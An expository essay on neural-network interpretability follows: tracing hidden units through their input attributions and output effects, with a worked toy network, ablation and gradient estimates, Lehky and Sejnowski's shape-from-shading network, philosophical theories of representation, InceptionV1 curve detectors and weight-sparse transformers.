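# Defining a Hidden Unit's Meaning by Its Upstream Causes and Downstream Effects

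## What a hidden unit's causes and effects are, and how they can be traced

An artificial neural network is a computer program that turns one set of numbers into another through many simple, connected parts. The input might be the brightness of the pixels in a photograph, and the output a score for each kind of object the photograph could show. In a language model, the input is an unfinished text and the output is a score for each word that could come next. A hidden unit is one of the parts between the input and the output. A training procedure adjusts the connections until the outputs are right. Engineers do not choose what each hidden unit does, and the procedure leaves no record of it.

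One way to find out what a hidden unit means is to trace backwards to whatever in the input makes it active, and forwards to whatever its activity does to the output. Researchers applied this idea to a small vision network in 1988 and were still applying it to language models in 2026. *ADAG* (2026), a method that automatically labels groups of neurons in a language model, gives each group one description of the input tokens (words or pieces of words) that cause it to activate and another of the output tokens it promotes or suppresses. An input attribution is a score for how much each part of the input contributed to a unit's activity. An output contribution is a score for how much the unit raised or lowered each possible output. Both scores depend on choices that the network does not determine. A network with three hidden units is enough to show this.

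### Layers, weights and gradients

A simple network arranges its units in layers. Each unit takes the numbers that earlier units produce, multiplies each one by a weight (the strength of that connection), adds the results together with a constant, and passes the sum through a fixed function. A common choice is ReLU, which leaves positive numbers alone and turns negative numbers into zero. The number that comes out is the unit's activation on that input. Here is a network small enough to work by hand, with inputs x1 and x2, hidden units a, b and c, and output y:

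a = ReLU(x1 + x2 − 1)
b = ReLU(x1 + x2 − 1)
c = ReLU(a − 0.5)
y = 2a − 3b + 4c

When x1 and x2 are both 1, a and b are both 1, c is 0.5, and y = 2 − 3 + 2 = 1. An image classifier or a language model computes one raw score like y, called a logit, for each possible answer, and finally converts the logits into probabilities.

The gradient of y with respect to a is the rate at which y changes when a changes very slightly. If a rises from 1 to 1.01, y rises from 1 to 1.06, so the gradient is 6. The direct connection from a to y contributes 2 of this, and the path through c contributes 4. Training uses gradients to adjust weights, and many tracing methods use them too.

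### The parts of a transformer

Current language models are mostly transformers. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) describes this design in a form that suits tracing. The model converts each token into a vector, a list of numbers, which starts a running total called the residual stream. Each token position has its own stream. Every layer computes something from the stream and adds the result back, so at any depth the stream is the sum of the original token vector and the outputs of all earlier layers. At the end, a matrix called the unembedding converts the stream into logits, one for each token in the vocabulary.

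Attention layers alternate with MLP layers. An attention layer consists of attention heads that work in parallel, each moving information from the stream at some token positions to the stream at another. Separate weights determine which positions a head reads from and what information it moves. An MLP (multi-layer perceptron) layer is a small network with one hidden layer, applied to each position separately. The units in that hidden layer are called MLP neurons, and there are typically four times as many as there are numbers in the stream at each position.

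Every layer adds to the same stream, so an early part of the model can connect directly to a much later part, however many layers lie in between. Multiplying the early part's output weights by the later part's input weights gives the strength of this connection, called a "virtual weight". Multiplying a neuron's output weights by the unembedding gives the neuron's direct effect on each logit. Elhage and colleagues leave out layer normalization, a rescaling step that they treat as mostly absorbable into other weights.

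### Why the inputs that excite a unit do not settle its role

The easiest way to guess what a unit does is to run many inputs through the network and look at the ones that activate it most. This method can't distinguish units a and b in the toy network. They have the same activation on every possible input, so their top examples are identical, even though one unit pushes y up and the other pushes it down.

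Top examples can also mislead about causes. Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues (2021), in *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT*, collected the sentences from different datasets that most activated neuron 221 in the last layer of BERT, an early transformer. The top sentences from the website Quora were questions about the meaning of songs. Those from Wikipedia began with a date and described historical events, and those from novels showed characters pulling things out of coats, pockets and briefcases. Across four datasets, the neurons the team checked had an average of 2.5 distinct patterns each.

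Their control condition is more damaging, because annotators saw patterns about as often for random directions, which are arbitrary weighted mixtures of neurons, as for single neurons. Two annotators both saw a pattern in 20 of 25 sets of top sentences for neurons and 27 of 33 sets for random directions, but in only 4 of 29 sets of sentences drawn at random. Part of the explanation is that BERT places similar sentences near one another, so the far end of almost any direction holds a cluster of similar sentences. A visible theme among a unit's top examples is therefore weak evidence that the network uses the unit for that theme.

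Some units respond to several unrelated things, and researchers call them polysemantic. *Zoom In* (Olah, Cammarata and colleagues, 2020) describes one in the image classifier InceptionV1 that responds to cat faces, cat legs and the fronts of cars. Olah and colleagues generated images to excite it and found cat eyes and whiskers, furry legs and shiny car fronts, with no subtle trait common to all of them. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023) describes a neuron in a small language model that responds to academic citations, English dialogue, web requests and Korean text. Polysemantic units make connections harder to trace. Olah and colleagues point out that a weight between two neurons with five meanings each represents 25 connections that cannot be considered separately.

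The best-known explanation is superposition, which *Toy Models of Superposition* (2022) studied in small artificial networks. A feature is a direction or learned unit that stands for one concept, and a network may have more features to represent than it has neurons. If each feature is rare, training can give every feature its own combination of neurons. These combinations overlap, so each neuron takes part in many features, but the overlaps seldom cause confusion because few features are present on any one input.

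A neuron can also be polysemantic, meaning that it responds to several features, without superposition. Bricken and colleagues imagine a model with a single neuron that is either on or off, and data with four mutually exclusive features, each of which predicts a different next token. If the neuron fires for only one feature, the model predicts that case perfectly and guesses among three tokens the rest of the time, for an average loss of (3/4) ln 3, about 0.8. If it fires for two features, the model always guesses between two tokens, and the loss is ln 2, about 0.7. Because training reduces loss, it favours the polysemantic neuron. Shi, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, add a geometrical case in which two features are at right angles to each other but both at a slant to the neuron axes, so each neuron responds to both. They report that nobody has measured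 how much each explanation contributes in a trained model.

To try to undo the mixing, researchers train a separate network, called a sparse autoencoder, on the activations of a finished model. Its encoder turns an activation vector x into a longer list of feature activations fᵢ(x), and its decoder rebuilds x as a constant vector plus the sum of fᵢ(x)dᵢ, where dᵢ is the direction for feature i. Training rewards accurate rebuilding and penalises large feature activations, so most features are zero on any one input. In their main example, Bricken and colleagues decomposed a layer of 512 neurons into 4,096 features. The training doesn't use the activations' effects later in the model, so researchers can use those effects to check the features. Bricken and colleagues want a feature's downstream effects to be consistent with the conditions that activate it.

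A transcoder is built almost like a sparse autoencoder, but it learns to reproduce an MLP layer's output from that layer's input, rather than to reproduce the activations it receives. It can therefore replace the layer during a trace. Dunefsky, Chlenski and Nanda (2024), in *Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits*, compared features from the two methods on Pythia-410M, a small language model, without knowing which method each feature came from. They found an interpretable pattern in 41 of 50 transcoder features and 38 of 50 autoencoder features, which is roughly a tie, so the case for transcoders rests on their usefulness for tracing.

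### Removing a unit, and estimating what removal would do

A unit's effect is measured on a specific number. In the toy network that number is y. In a larger network the researcher has to pick one logit or some function of several. *Causal Interpretation of Neural Network Computations with Contribution Decomposition* (2026) calls this quantity the contribution target. The most direct way to test a unit's effect is ablation, which means replacing the unit's activation with a neutral value such as zero and running the rest of the network again. For the toy network at x1 = x2 = 1, the results are as follows:

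| Intervention | a | b | c | y | Change in y |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 1 | 0.5 | 1 | 0 |
| Set a to 0, let c respond | 0 | 1 | 0 | −3 | −4 |
| Set a to 0, keep c at 0.5 | 0 | 1 | 0.5 | −1 | −2 |
| Set b to 0 | 1 | 0 | 0.5 | 4 | +3 |
| Set a and b to 0, let c respond | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | −1 |

The total effect of a unit is the change in the output when the unit changes and everything after it can respond. Changing a from zero to its activation of 1 has a total effect of 4. The direct effect is the part that reaches the target without passing through any other unit under study. For a, the direct effect is 2, and the remaining 2 passes through c. Unit b feeds only y, so its direct and total effects are both −3. The distinction comes from the general study of causation, where Judea Pearl defined it formally. *Direct and Indirect Effects* (2013) defines the direct effect as the sensitivity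 of one variable to another while all other factors in the analysis stay fixed.

Ablation requires a separate run for each unit, and a large language model has millions of neurons. A common shortcut is to multiply each unit's activation by the gradient of the output with respect to that activation, since one backward pass computes all the gradients. *Neuron-Level Analysis of Cultural Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025) justifies this estimate as the first-order Taylor approximation to the effect of setting the neuron to zero. The approximation takes the slope at the unit's current activation and assumes that the slope stays constant between that activation and zero.

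For b the assumption holds, and the shortcut correctly gives −3. For a it gives 6 × 1 = 6, while ablation gives 4. The difference comes entirely from the ReLU in c. As a falls from 1 to 0, c falls from 0.5 to zero and stops there, which lowers y by 2. Had c kept falling at its initial rate, it would have reached −0.5 and lowered y by 4. The slope of y with respect to a is therefore 6 when a is above 0.5 and 2 when it is below. Averaging the slope from a = 1 to a = 0 gives the correct value, 4. This is the idea behind integrated gradients, the method in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (2017).

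The backward trace has a similar problem. Setting x1 to zero lowers a from 1 to 0, and so does setting x2 to zero instead. Each input therefore seems to account for all of a, and the two contributions add up to 2 although a is only 1. This happens because a needs both inputs, and removing them one at a time counts that joint requirement twice.

### Counting paths

Another way to trace a unit is to follow individual paths, which are chains of connections from an input through particular units to an output. In the toy network, three paths lead from x1 to y: one through a, one through b, and one through a and then c. Multiplying the weights along each path gives 2, −3 and 4, respectively. Their sum, 3, is the gradient of y with respect to x1 at this input. Here the list of paths is more informative than the sum because it shows the large negative contribution through b.

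Such lists soon become too long to write out. *Neural Path Features and Neural Path Kernel* (2020) gives the number of paths in a fully connected network with one output as n × wᵈ, where n is the number of inputs, w is the width of each hidden layer and d is the number of hidden layers. With three hidden layers of 1,000 units, one billion paths connect a single input to a single output, though they run through only about two million weights. Backpropagation, the standard procedure for computing gradients, works backwards one layer at a time and obtains the sum over all billion paths with an amount of computation that grows with the number of weights. *Generalizing Backpropagation for Gradient-Based Interpretability* (2023) notes that the number of paths usually grows exponentially with depth, so methods that list paths one by one are limited to networks with very few paths.

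A path carries nothing on a given input if any unit along it has an activation of zero. For example, at x1 = 1 and x2 = 0.2, a is only 0.2 and c is zero, so only two of the three paths from x1 remain active.

Transformers have even more routes, because the residual stream lets information skip any layer. For a model with one attention layer and no MLP, Elhage and colleagues could write the logits as a sum with one term per attention head plus one for the direct path from token to unembedding. The direct path helps to capture simple word pairs, such as "Obama" after "Barack". GPT-3 has 96 attention layers and 96 MLP layers. If a route can pass through or skip each of them, there are 2^192 routes, even without counting individual heads and neurons separately. Anyone tracing causes and effects in practice has to discard nearly all of these routes or merge them into groups.

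### Four choices behind every trace

Anyone who traces a unit has to decide what to count as the unit, what baseline to measure against, whether to describe one input or many, and what to hold fixed. *The Quest for the Right Mediator* (2024), a survey of causal methods in interpretability, observes that researchers often don't explicitly define the basic units of their explanations. In the toy network, merging a and b would be natural because they have identical causes. The merged unit has a total effect of 1 and looks like a weak promoter of y, although it contains a strong promoter and a strong suppressor.

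In language models, the choice of unit is mostly between neurons and learned features, and recent evidence has made it harder. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (2026) traced behaviour to individual MLP neurons with interpretable causal roles, without using a sparse dictionary. In *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders*, Shabalin and Piotrowski (2026) examined 13 publicly available transcoders and found that many of their features are close copies of single neurons. In the late layers of the Gemma models, these copies made up 6% to 37% of the features, depending on model size, but 58% to 83% of all feature activations. The other features varied more between training runs, so it is doubtful that they correspond to anything definite in the model. However, while neurons were about as easy to interpret as transcoder features at their highest activations, they were noticeably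 harder to interpret across their full range of activation.

A unit's effect is measured by replacing its activation with a baseline, so different baselines measure different effects. Zero is the usual baseline, but it may be an unusual activation for a unit that is nearly always on. One alternative is the unit's average activation. If x1 and x2 are independent and each is 0 or 1 equally often, the average activation of a is 0.25, and replacing a with 0.25 lowers y by 3.5, whereas replacing it with zero lowers y by 4. Another alternative is patching, which inserts the activation that the unit has on a different input.

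A trace on one input may not hold for another. At x1 = 1 and x2 = 0.2, removing a lowers y by 0.4, and this effect is entirely direct because c is inactive. Someone who studied only this input would not learn that a can also affect y through c. Averaging over inputs does not solve the problem. Over the four inputs made of zeros and ones, the average total effect of a is 1, but the effect is not 1 on any of them. Dunefsky and colleagues give the example of a feature for Polish surnames that activates a later feature on one input. That trace does not show whether other surnames would also activate the later feature, or whether Polish surnames always do.

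Their transcoders give a partial answer. An earlier feature's contribution to a later one is the earlier feature's activation, which depends on the input, times a fixed number that comes from the weights alone (the dot product of the earlier feature's decoder vector with the later feature's encoder vector). This number describes the connection on every input, but it does not determine whether the later feature will become active, because other contributions also count. For example, the connection from a to c has a weight of 1 on every input, but c stays inactive until a exceeds 0.5.

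Direct and total effects differ in which variables are held fixed, and a direct effect can also depend on the values at which they are held. *Direct and Indirect Effects* (2019), a later paper with the same main title as Pearl's, sets out two of his definitions. A controlled direct effect keeps the intermediate variable at a value the researcher picks. A natural direct effect keeps it at the value it would have had under the baseline. In the toy network both give 2 for a, because the output adds up its inputs. If the output were the product of a and c, holding c at 0.5 would give a direct effect of 0.5, and holding it at its baseline value of zero would give a direct effect of zero.

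Letting later units respond can also hide a unit's effect. Suppose we add a unit d = ReLU(1 − a) to the toy network, feeding y with a weight of 4. At x1 = x2 = 1, d is 0. Setting a to zero raises d to 1, which adds 4 to y and returns it to its original value. The total effect of a is now zero, though its direct effect is still 2. *The Hydra Effect* (2023), a study of self-repair in language models, found similar compensation in a real model. Removing an attention layer caused a later one to substantially increase its effect on the output, making up part of the loss. The model had been trained without dropout, which switches off random units during training, so the compensation was not simply learned from having units switched off.

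## Units that judge surface curvature from shading

Lehky and Sejnowski (1988), in *Network model of shape-from-shading*, trained a small network to estimate a surface's curvature from the shading in an image. Many of its hidden units responded to light much like certain brain cells that physiologists commonly took to be edge or bar detectors. But the training images contained no sharp edges. The researchers found out what the units were doing by looking at their outgoing connections.

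### The task and the network

A cylinder curves around its circumference but is straight along its length, while a ball curves equally in every direction. At any point on a smooth surface, the largest and smallest curvatures, called the principal curvatures, lie along two directions at right angles to each other. Together with the direction of the larger one, they describe the local shape. Moving a lamp changes the shading but not the shape. The network had to recover the curvatures and their direction regardless of where the light came from or where the surface lay within its small field of view.

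Sejnowski and Lehky (1987) had already described the construction in detail in *Neural Network Models of Visual Processing*, a chapter for a neuroscience course. They generated 2,000 images of matte, parabolic surfaces that differed in curvature, orientation, position and direction of light. Shading alone doesn't show whether a surface bulges outwards or inwards, because a bump lit from above looks like a hollow lit from below. They removed this ambiguity by always placing the light above the surface and giving both principal curvatures the same sign, which excludes saddle shapes.

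The network had 122 input units, 27 hidden units and 24 output units. The inputs formed two overlapping hexagonal grids of 61 units each. Like cells in the retina, units in one grid responded to spots brighter than their surroundings, and units in the other responded to darker spots. The input units measured how the brightness gradient changed from place to place rather than brightness itself, which partly compensated for differences in lighting.

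The output units formed a grid of four rows and six columns, and each column had a preferred orientation. Two rows represented the smaller principal curvature and two the larger, with one row in each pair for convex surfaces and one for concave. Each output unit responded to a broad range of surfaces, so its activation alone was ambiguous. The relative activations of several units determined the orientation, much as the relative activations of three kinds of receptor in the eye determine a colour. This scheme worked less well for the amount of curvature, because the preferred values, +8 and −8, were so far apart that the units' ranges did not overlap. Sejnowski and Lehky acknowledged that the network represented curvature poorly.

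Training started from small random weights and used backpropagation to adjust them slightly after each image. After about 40,000 presentations, the outputs had an average correlation of 0.9 with the correct values, and the network also performed well on new images. Other training runs reached the same accuracy. About 20 hidden units were enough, and removing the surplus ones did not affect performance.

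### Receptive fields and projective fields

A unit's receptive field is the pattern of input that drives it, and for these hidden units the incoming weights show it directly. Light tends to activate a unit where its weights are excitatory and silence it where they are inhibitory. Most of the hidden units had excitatory and inhibitory regions arranged at a particular angle, so a bar or edge of light at that angle would excite them. David Hubel and Torsten Wiesel had reported in 1962 that single cells in a cat's visual cortex respond more strongly to such bars and edges than to spots of light. Physiologists generally assumed that the cells' function was to detect the boundaries of objects.

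Lehky and Sejnowski argued that a neuron's function also depends on its connections to later neurons, which they called its projective field. In their network, a hidden unit's projective field is its set of 24 outgoing weights. They had chosen what each output stood for, so they could interpret these weights by laying them out on the output grid. Weights that differ between columns show that the unit helps to determine orientation, and weights that differ between rows show that it helps to determine curvature.

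Sejnowski and Lehky found distinct groups of hidden units when they read the units this way. Some distinguished strongly among the columns but hardly among the rows, so they signaled the direction of greatest curvature. Others distinguished convex from concave surfaces but hardly distinguished orientations. One of these strongly inhibited the outputs for convex surfaces, whatever their orientation. A few units had circular receptive fields, and their outgoing weights separated the larger curvature from the smaller. These units appeared to carry information about the ratio of the two curvatures.

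The same three kinds of unit appeared in every training run, so they did not depend on one particular set of starting weights. But some receptive fields were irregular, and Sejnowski and Lehky acknowledged that combinations of units might carry information that can't be found in any single unit. They also relied on the weights to infer what each kind of unit does. A more direct test would be to remove all the orientation units, for example, and check whether the network then misjudged orientation but not convexity.

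### What stimuli alone can show a physiologist

A physiologist who records from a cell while showing an animal bars, edges and spots learns about the cell's receptive field, but can't safely infer the cell's function from that alone. The shading network is a counterexample to that inference, because it developed edge-like receptive fields for a task with no edges in it.

The output units are an even clearer example, because Sejnowski and Lehky had trained them to signal curvature. Someone who had only recordings of the units' responses to bars of light would have no reason to guess this. Each unit preferred bars of a certain orientation, responded evenly to such a bar anywhere in its receptive field, and responded less when the bar was too long. Some cells in the visual cortex, known as complex cells, behave in the same way.

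These results show that the known responses of cells in the visual cortex are compatible with computing shape from shading as well as with detecting edges, but not that the cells actually compute shape from shading. Sejnowski and Lehky gave some reasons to think they might. Boundaries are rare in images, yet most of these cells respond best to bars and edges, and they also respond, though weakly, to gradual changes in brightness. People can also estimate the slant of a surface from its shading, though only roughly.

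They proposed testing cortical cells with images of curved surfaces. By their own argument, this experiment could not determine a cell's function, because it would only identify more stimuli that excite the cell. Researchers would also need to observe the cell's effects on later cells, which is much harder in a brain than in a simulation.

### Content from causes, from use, or from both

Philosophers have a related dispute about what gives an internal state its content, or makes it about one thing and not another. One tradition starts from what the state indicates. Tree rings carry information about a tree's age because the two vary together lawfully, whether or not anyone counts the rings. Fred Dretske tried to base an account of representation on this kind of information. *The Presupposition Problem in Representation Genesis* (2026) points out that he did not equate information with representation.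 For Dretske, a representation also has to play a role in the system's processing as the bearer of its content.

If indication alone determines what the hidden units mean, each unit has too many possible meanings, because its activation varies with bars, edges and the shading of curved surfaces. The units also can never be wrong. *Is there a future for AI without representation?* (2025) describes information as whatever one can learn from a thing's causal history, so information, unlike a representation, cannot be false. If a dark bar printed on flat paper activates a hidden unit, and the activation only indicates "a bar or a curved surface", the activation is correct.

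On Ruth Millikan's account, the content of a state is roughly the condition that must hold for its consumers, the parts of the system that use it, to perform their function successfully. The consumers of a hidden unit in the shading network are the output units, and their function is to match the curvature of the surface. The hidden unit's content is therefore about curvature, and the unit that responds to the printed bar is misrepresenting flat paper as curved. A projective field supplies only part of such an account. It shows which outputs a unit raises or lowers, but a consumer theory also requires those outputs to have a function, which training supplied in this case.

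Other theories combine upstream causes and downstream effects. Nicholas Shea explains representation through internal states that have a usable relation to the world, such as a correlation, and that interact in internal processes. Both the relation and the processes must serve some task or function, which a system can acquire through learning or natural selection. On this account, a hidden unit that correlated perfectly with curvature would not represent it if the unit's outgoing weights were zero, because the unit would have no effect on the network's answers. *Use and usability* (2026), a paper on representation in several sciences, similarly argues that information in one brain area may not count as a representation if it is not available to any other part of the system.

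*Operationalising Representation in Natural Language Processing* (Harding, 2023) turned ideas of this kind into criteria for language models. Harding divides a model at some layer into an upstream part, which produces the activations, and a downstream part, which turns them into an output. The activations represent a property of the input if they carry information about it, the model uses that information to perform its task, and they could in principle misrepresent the property. She offers these criteria as building blocks for a theory of representation and does not claim they are strictly necessary and sufficient.

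To test whether activations carry information about a property, a researcher trains a probe, a small classifier that predicts the property from the activations, and checks it on new inputs. This tests for correlation. To test whether the model uses this information, the researcher changes the activations so that the property is harder to recover, leaves information about other properties intact, and checks whether the output gets worse in the expected way. In Harding's example, a model continuing "the man with the children" assigns 99% probability to "is" and 1% to "are". If the change removed information about whether the subject is singular, the split should move towards 50–50. A shift to 99% "was" and 1% "were" would not count, because the model would still be treating the subject as singular.

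The test for misrepresentation corrects the information instead of removing it. Harding imagines that BERT wrongly classifies "John danced waltzes across the room" as ungrammatical, and that someone blames an internal state that represents "waltzes" as a verb. Changing that state towards "noun" should then make BERT more likely to accept the sentence. *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (2025) applies the three criteria to a small network that compares pairs of items. In one case, the paper finds it natural to describe part of the network as misrepresenting two inputs as the same, which may help explain why the network gives the wrong answer.

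The shading network also has a natural test case, a bump lit from below. The bump's shading should resemble that of a hollow lit from above, so the network should answer "concave". Whether a hidden unit has then misrepresented the surface depends on the theory. Harding counts unusual inputs as one possible source of misrepresentation, but notes that some philosophers would disagree when nothing has gone wrong inside the system.

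Yetman (2025), in *Representation in large language models*, accepts a very similar information condition but rejects the requirement that misrepresentation be possible. Harding includes that requirement on the grounds that correct representations help to explain success and incorrect ones help to explain failure. Yetman replies that accuracy alone explains neither. A driver who systematically misreads an accurate map of Toronto will keep getting lost, and one who uses only the highways will do well with a map that is wrong about all the other streets. These examples weaken the link between accuracy and success, but they don't show that something could be a representation without being able to misrepresent, since the second driver's map does misrepresent streets. Yetman's separate example for that claim is knowledge, which is a representational state even though nobody can know something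 false.

He also objects that Harding ties representation to a particular task. If a map represents the layout of Toronto, it should help explain journeys between any two points in the city, not just one route. He therefore asks that a representation play a causal role in robust behaviour related to the feature, across different tasks. The disagreement makes little difference for the shading network, which has only one task. It matters more for a language model, where a unit might affect verb endings in one text and something quite different in another.

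### Why one hidden layer made the trace easy

Harding's tests need probes because nobody knows in advance how a language model's later layers decode an activation. She asks for changes that work against every plausible probe, but concedes that experiments can only approximate this and treats the resulting evidence as a matter of degree. In the shading network, the outgoing weights are the decoder. Each hidden unit has 24, and they make up its entire downstream trace.

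This network also avoids most of the choices that complicate a trace. Each path from an input to an output passes through exactly one hidden unit, so only 122 × 27 = 3,294 paths lead to each output. No hidden unit feeds another, so a unit's direct and total effects are the same, and no later hidden unit can compensate when it is removed. The weights are the same for every image and do not depend on a baseline. The sign of a weight into an output unit determines whether it raises or lowers the output, because the output unit passes its summed input through an S-shaped function that always rises. The function flattens at both ends, so the weights do not give the exact size of an effect.

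Lehky and Sejnowski knew what every output meant because they had chosen the meanings. If they had added a second hidden layer, the outgoing weights of the first would have led to units whose meanings were unknown. Researchers face this problem when they read weights across several layers of an image classifier.

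## Car and curve detectors read from an image classifier's weights

InceptionV1 sorts photographs into the categories of ImageNet, a large collection of labelled images. It has many hidden layers, so most of its weights connect one unit of unknown meaning to another. In *An Introduction to Circuits in CNNs*, Olah divides reading such a network into two steps, first understanding the units and then the weights that connect them. The units come first because a large weight between two units is informative only to someone who knows what both respond to.

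### A car detector and the layer after it

InceptionV1 is a convolutional network, so each unit applies the same weights at every position in the image. The weights connecting two units in neighbouring layers form a small grid, with one weight for each relative position. When the earlier unit is active near the top of the later unit's field of view, a positive weight in the top row of a 5 × 5 grid excites the later unit and a negative weight inhibits it.

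Olah and colleagues used these grids to explain a unit in layer mixed4c that responds to cars. It combines signals from earlier units that detect windows, car bodies and wheels. Windows excite it at the top of the grid and wheels excite it at the bottom. The unit therefore responds more strongly when these parts are arranged as they are on an upright car.

The outgoing weights are harder to interpret. The network spreads the car signal over several units in the next layer that seem mainly to detect other things, especially dogs, instead of forming another pure car detector there. Someone who read these weights as Lehky and Sejnowski read theirs might conclude that the car detector helps the network recognise dogs.

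Olah and colleagues interpret this mixing of cars and dogs as superposition, which causes little confusion if the two rarely appear together. The network had already separated cars from dogs one layer earlier, so they infer that the mixing doesn't just reflect difficulty in telling them apart. To learn how the car detector affects the output, a researcher would have to follow a pattern of activity across many dog units, which no single outgoing weight describes.

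Incoming weights, however, can reveal differences that a unit's top images would not show. InceptionV1 has units that respond to a dog's head whichever way it faces. Olah and colleagues found two mirrored chains of units running through three layers, one for heads facing left and one for heads facing right. The chains inhibit each other, and a later unit responds to either. More direct routes also exist, so the chains are only part of the mechanism. Training could instead have produced such a unit by adding up eyes, fur and snouts wherever they appear.

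### Ten units that detect curves

*Curve Detectors* (Cammarata, Goh and colleagues, 2020) is the most thorough study of this kind. It covers ten units in an earlier layer, mixed3b. The researchers argue that each unit responds to curves in a particular orientation and that together the units span all orientations. Much of their evidence comes from the units' responses to images. When they generated images to excite the units as strongly as possible, they always got images of curves, even when the procedure rewarded variety.

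Generated images show only what causes the highest activations. To study the rest of the range, Cammarata labelled over 800 images by hand without seeing how strongly each one activated unit 379. His labels matched the activations well. Strong activations went with clear curves, weaker ones with flawed curves, and the most negative values (before the ReLU) with curves facing another way. But the unit is active in only 11% of cases, and seldom strongly. Most of the images he labelled as curves activated the unit weakly or not at all, because such activations are so much more common.

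Cammarata and colleagues therefore weighted each activation by its size. By this measure, curves and imperfect curves account for 55% of the unit's activity. They attribute the rest to labelling errors and noisy images. To support this, they traced activations back to the previous layer, where each unit's contribution is its activation times its weight. When they generated images from these contributions, faint curves appeared in many photographs that Cammarata had labelled as unrelated. Many of the unit's top images are clocks, which could be mistaken for what it detects, but the contributions come from the curves in them. However, the trace relies on earlier units of the same network, so it is weaker evidence than a second person's labels would be.

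Drawn curves gave a cleaner test because the researchers could vary one property at a time. The best drawings raised unit 379 to 24 standard deviations above its average on the dataset. It responded to curves with a wide range of radii, and colour and brightness had little effect, but its activation fell as a curve turned away from the preferred orientation. It also responded weakly to straight edges and to angles whose sides lined up with the curve. Barely visible changes to a drawing could shift the units' activations by several standard deviations.

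When Cammarata and colleagues rotated photographs of curves, each unit's activation faded as the next unit's rose. The ten units leave some gaps between orientations, but other units that respond to curves in two different orientations partly fill them. *The Missing Curve Detectors of InceptionV1* (2024) applied sparse autoencoders to the network's early layers and found curve detectors that were missing from the original family. The family had looked less complete than it was because the earlier analysis treated single neurons as its units.

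### Weights in the shape of a curve

Olah and colleagues also examined the weights between curve detectors in mixed3b and simpler ones in the layer before it. Between an earlier and a later detector with the same orientation, they found positive weights along a curve, surrounded by small negative or zero weights. The later detector adds up the earlier detector's responses to short stretches of curve at each point along its own preferred curve. Earlier detectors with the opposite orientation have negative weights along the same curve.

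The whole pattern of weights rotates to match the orientation of the later detector, so explaining one unit explains most of the family. This regularity also makes the labels more credible. Researchers had labelled the units by looking at images, and that procedure would not cause the weights between two mislabelled units to form a curve or to rotate in step with the labels.

In the next layer, the curve detectors feed units for circles, spirals and three-dimensional shapes, where curves would be expected to be useful. But the labels of those units are themselves open to interpretation. One appears to detect upward-facing curves, but the images that activate it most strongly include the rims of cups and pans seen from an angle, and Cammarata and colleagues consider it better described as a detector of tilted circles.

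The most demanding test was to write the weights by hand. In *Curve Circuits*, Cammarata, Goh and colleagues (2021) built an artificial version of the circuit from their account of the mechanism. Edge filters feed units for short lines, which feed units for longer lines and simple curves, which feed the final curve detectors. The artificial network has hundreds of units over five layers and roughly 50,000 parameters. A small Python program set the weights according to the rules the researchers had inferred.

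They then showed the same drawn curves to both networks. Across a range of radii and orientations, the artificial units responded roughly as the trained ones did, although they handled colour and texture less well. This shows that the mechanism is enough to detect curves, but not that the trained units use nothing else. Olah and colleagues acknowledge that the trained network also has many smaller weights whose role they do not understand.

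### Multiplying weights through a layer

Some of these grids are not weights that the network contains. In the part of InceptionV1 that holds the curve detectors, signals first pass through a narrow intermediate layer, whose units are hard to interpret. Olah and colleagues therefore multiplied the weights on either side of it to get a single connection between the units they wanted to compare. In 2021, Chelsea Voss and colleagues called such products "expanded weights". For an earlier unit i, a later unit j and intermediate units k, the expanded weight is

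E(i, j) = Σₖ w(i → k) × w(k → j)

The same multiplication can be repeated through any number of layers. The result does not describe the connection exactly, because the intermediate units apply a ReLU instead of passing on their inputs unchanged.

The toy network from the first section shows how large the error can be. The expanded weight from x1 to y is 3, the sum over its three paths. This is the correct rate of change when x1 + x2 is above 1.5, because a, b and c are then all active. When the sum is between 1 and 1.5, c is inactive and the true rate is −1, so the expanded weight has the wrong sign. Below 1, all three units are inactive and the true rate is zero.

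For the curve detectors, the multiplication skips only one ReLU, and Olah and colleagues consider the simplification useful. Still, the backward trace for unit 379 is only approximate, because it treated the unit's summed input as a linear function of the previous layer, which is true only if the ReLU in between is ignored. The problem grows over many layers because each layer adds conditions that determine which paths carry signal. A researcher can avoid it by checking which units are active on a particular image, but the trace then describes only that image.

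### Why dense language models are harder to read

Researchers call an ordinary language model dense because nearly all its weights are nonzero. If the residual stream has 2,048 numbers at each position, every MLP neuron reads from and adds to all of them. The virtual weight between two neurons in different layers is a sum of 2,048 products, so it is almost never exactly zero. Almost every neuron is therefore connected to every neuron in every later layer, and many of these connections are accidental, arising because features share the same space.

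Polysemantic neurons also make a transformer's weights harder to interpret, as they do in InceptionV1. In a convolutional network, the weights fix the relative positions of connected units. But a transformer's attention heads read from different positions depending on the text, so the weights alone do not determine whether a signal from one unit reaches another.

One response is to train a sparse autoencoder or a transcoder on the finished model and trace the features it learns. Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) changed the model instead, objecting in *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* that the resulting circuits may partly reflect the chosen features and not just the model's own mechanisms.

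### Training with most weights at zero

Gao and colleagues at OpenAI trained small transformers on Python code. After each training step, they set all but the largest weights in each matrix to zero, and they gradually reduced how many they kept. In the sparsest models, about one weight in 1,000 was nonzero. Each neuron could then read from and write to only a few places in the residual stream, which made it harder for training to spread a concept over many neurons.

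Gao and colleagues wrote 20 simple tasks in which the model chooses between two continuations. For each task, they used pruning to search for the smallest circuit that performs it. Pruning learns an on/off switch for every small part of the model while penalising both errors and the number of parts left on. A part that is switched off is fixed at its average activation over the training data. They required a loss of 0.15, or roughly 86% probability on the correct continuation. The circuits in sparse models were about 16 times smaller than those in dense models that predicted code equally well.

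Their clearest circuit closes a Python string with the same type of quotation mark, single or double, that opened it. Two neurons in the first MLP layer process the opening mark. One produces a positive signal for both types, which indicates where the string began. The other produces a positive signal for a double mark and a negative signal for a single one.

An attention head in layer 10 copies this information to the end of the string. At the current position, the head computes a number called a query, and at each earlier position it computes a key and a value. The product of the query and key determines how much of each value the head copies. Here the query is a positive constant and the key comes from the first neuron's signal, so the head copies mostly from the opening mark. The value comes from the second neuron's signal, so the head outputs a positive number after a double mark and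 a negative number after a single mark. This output raises the logit of the matching closing mark.

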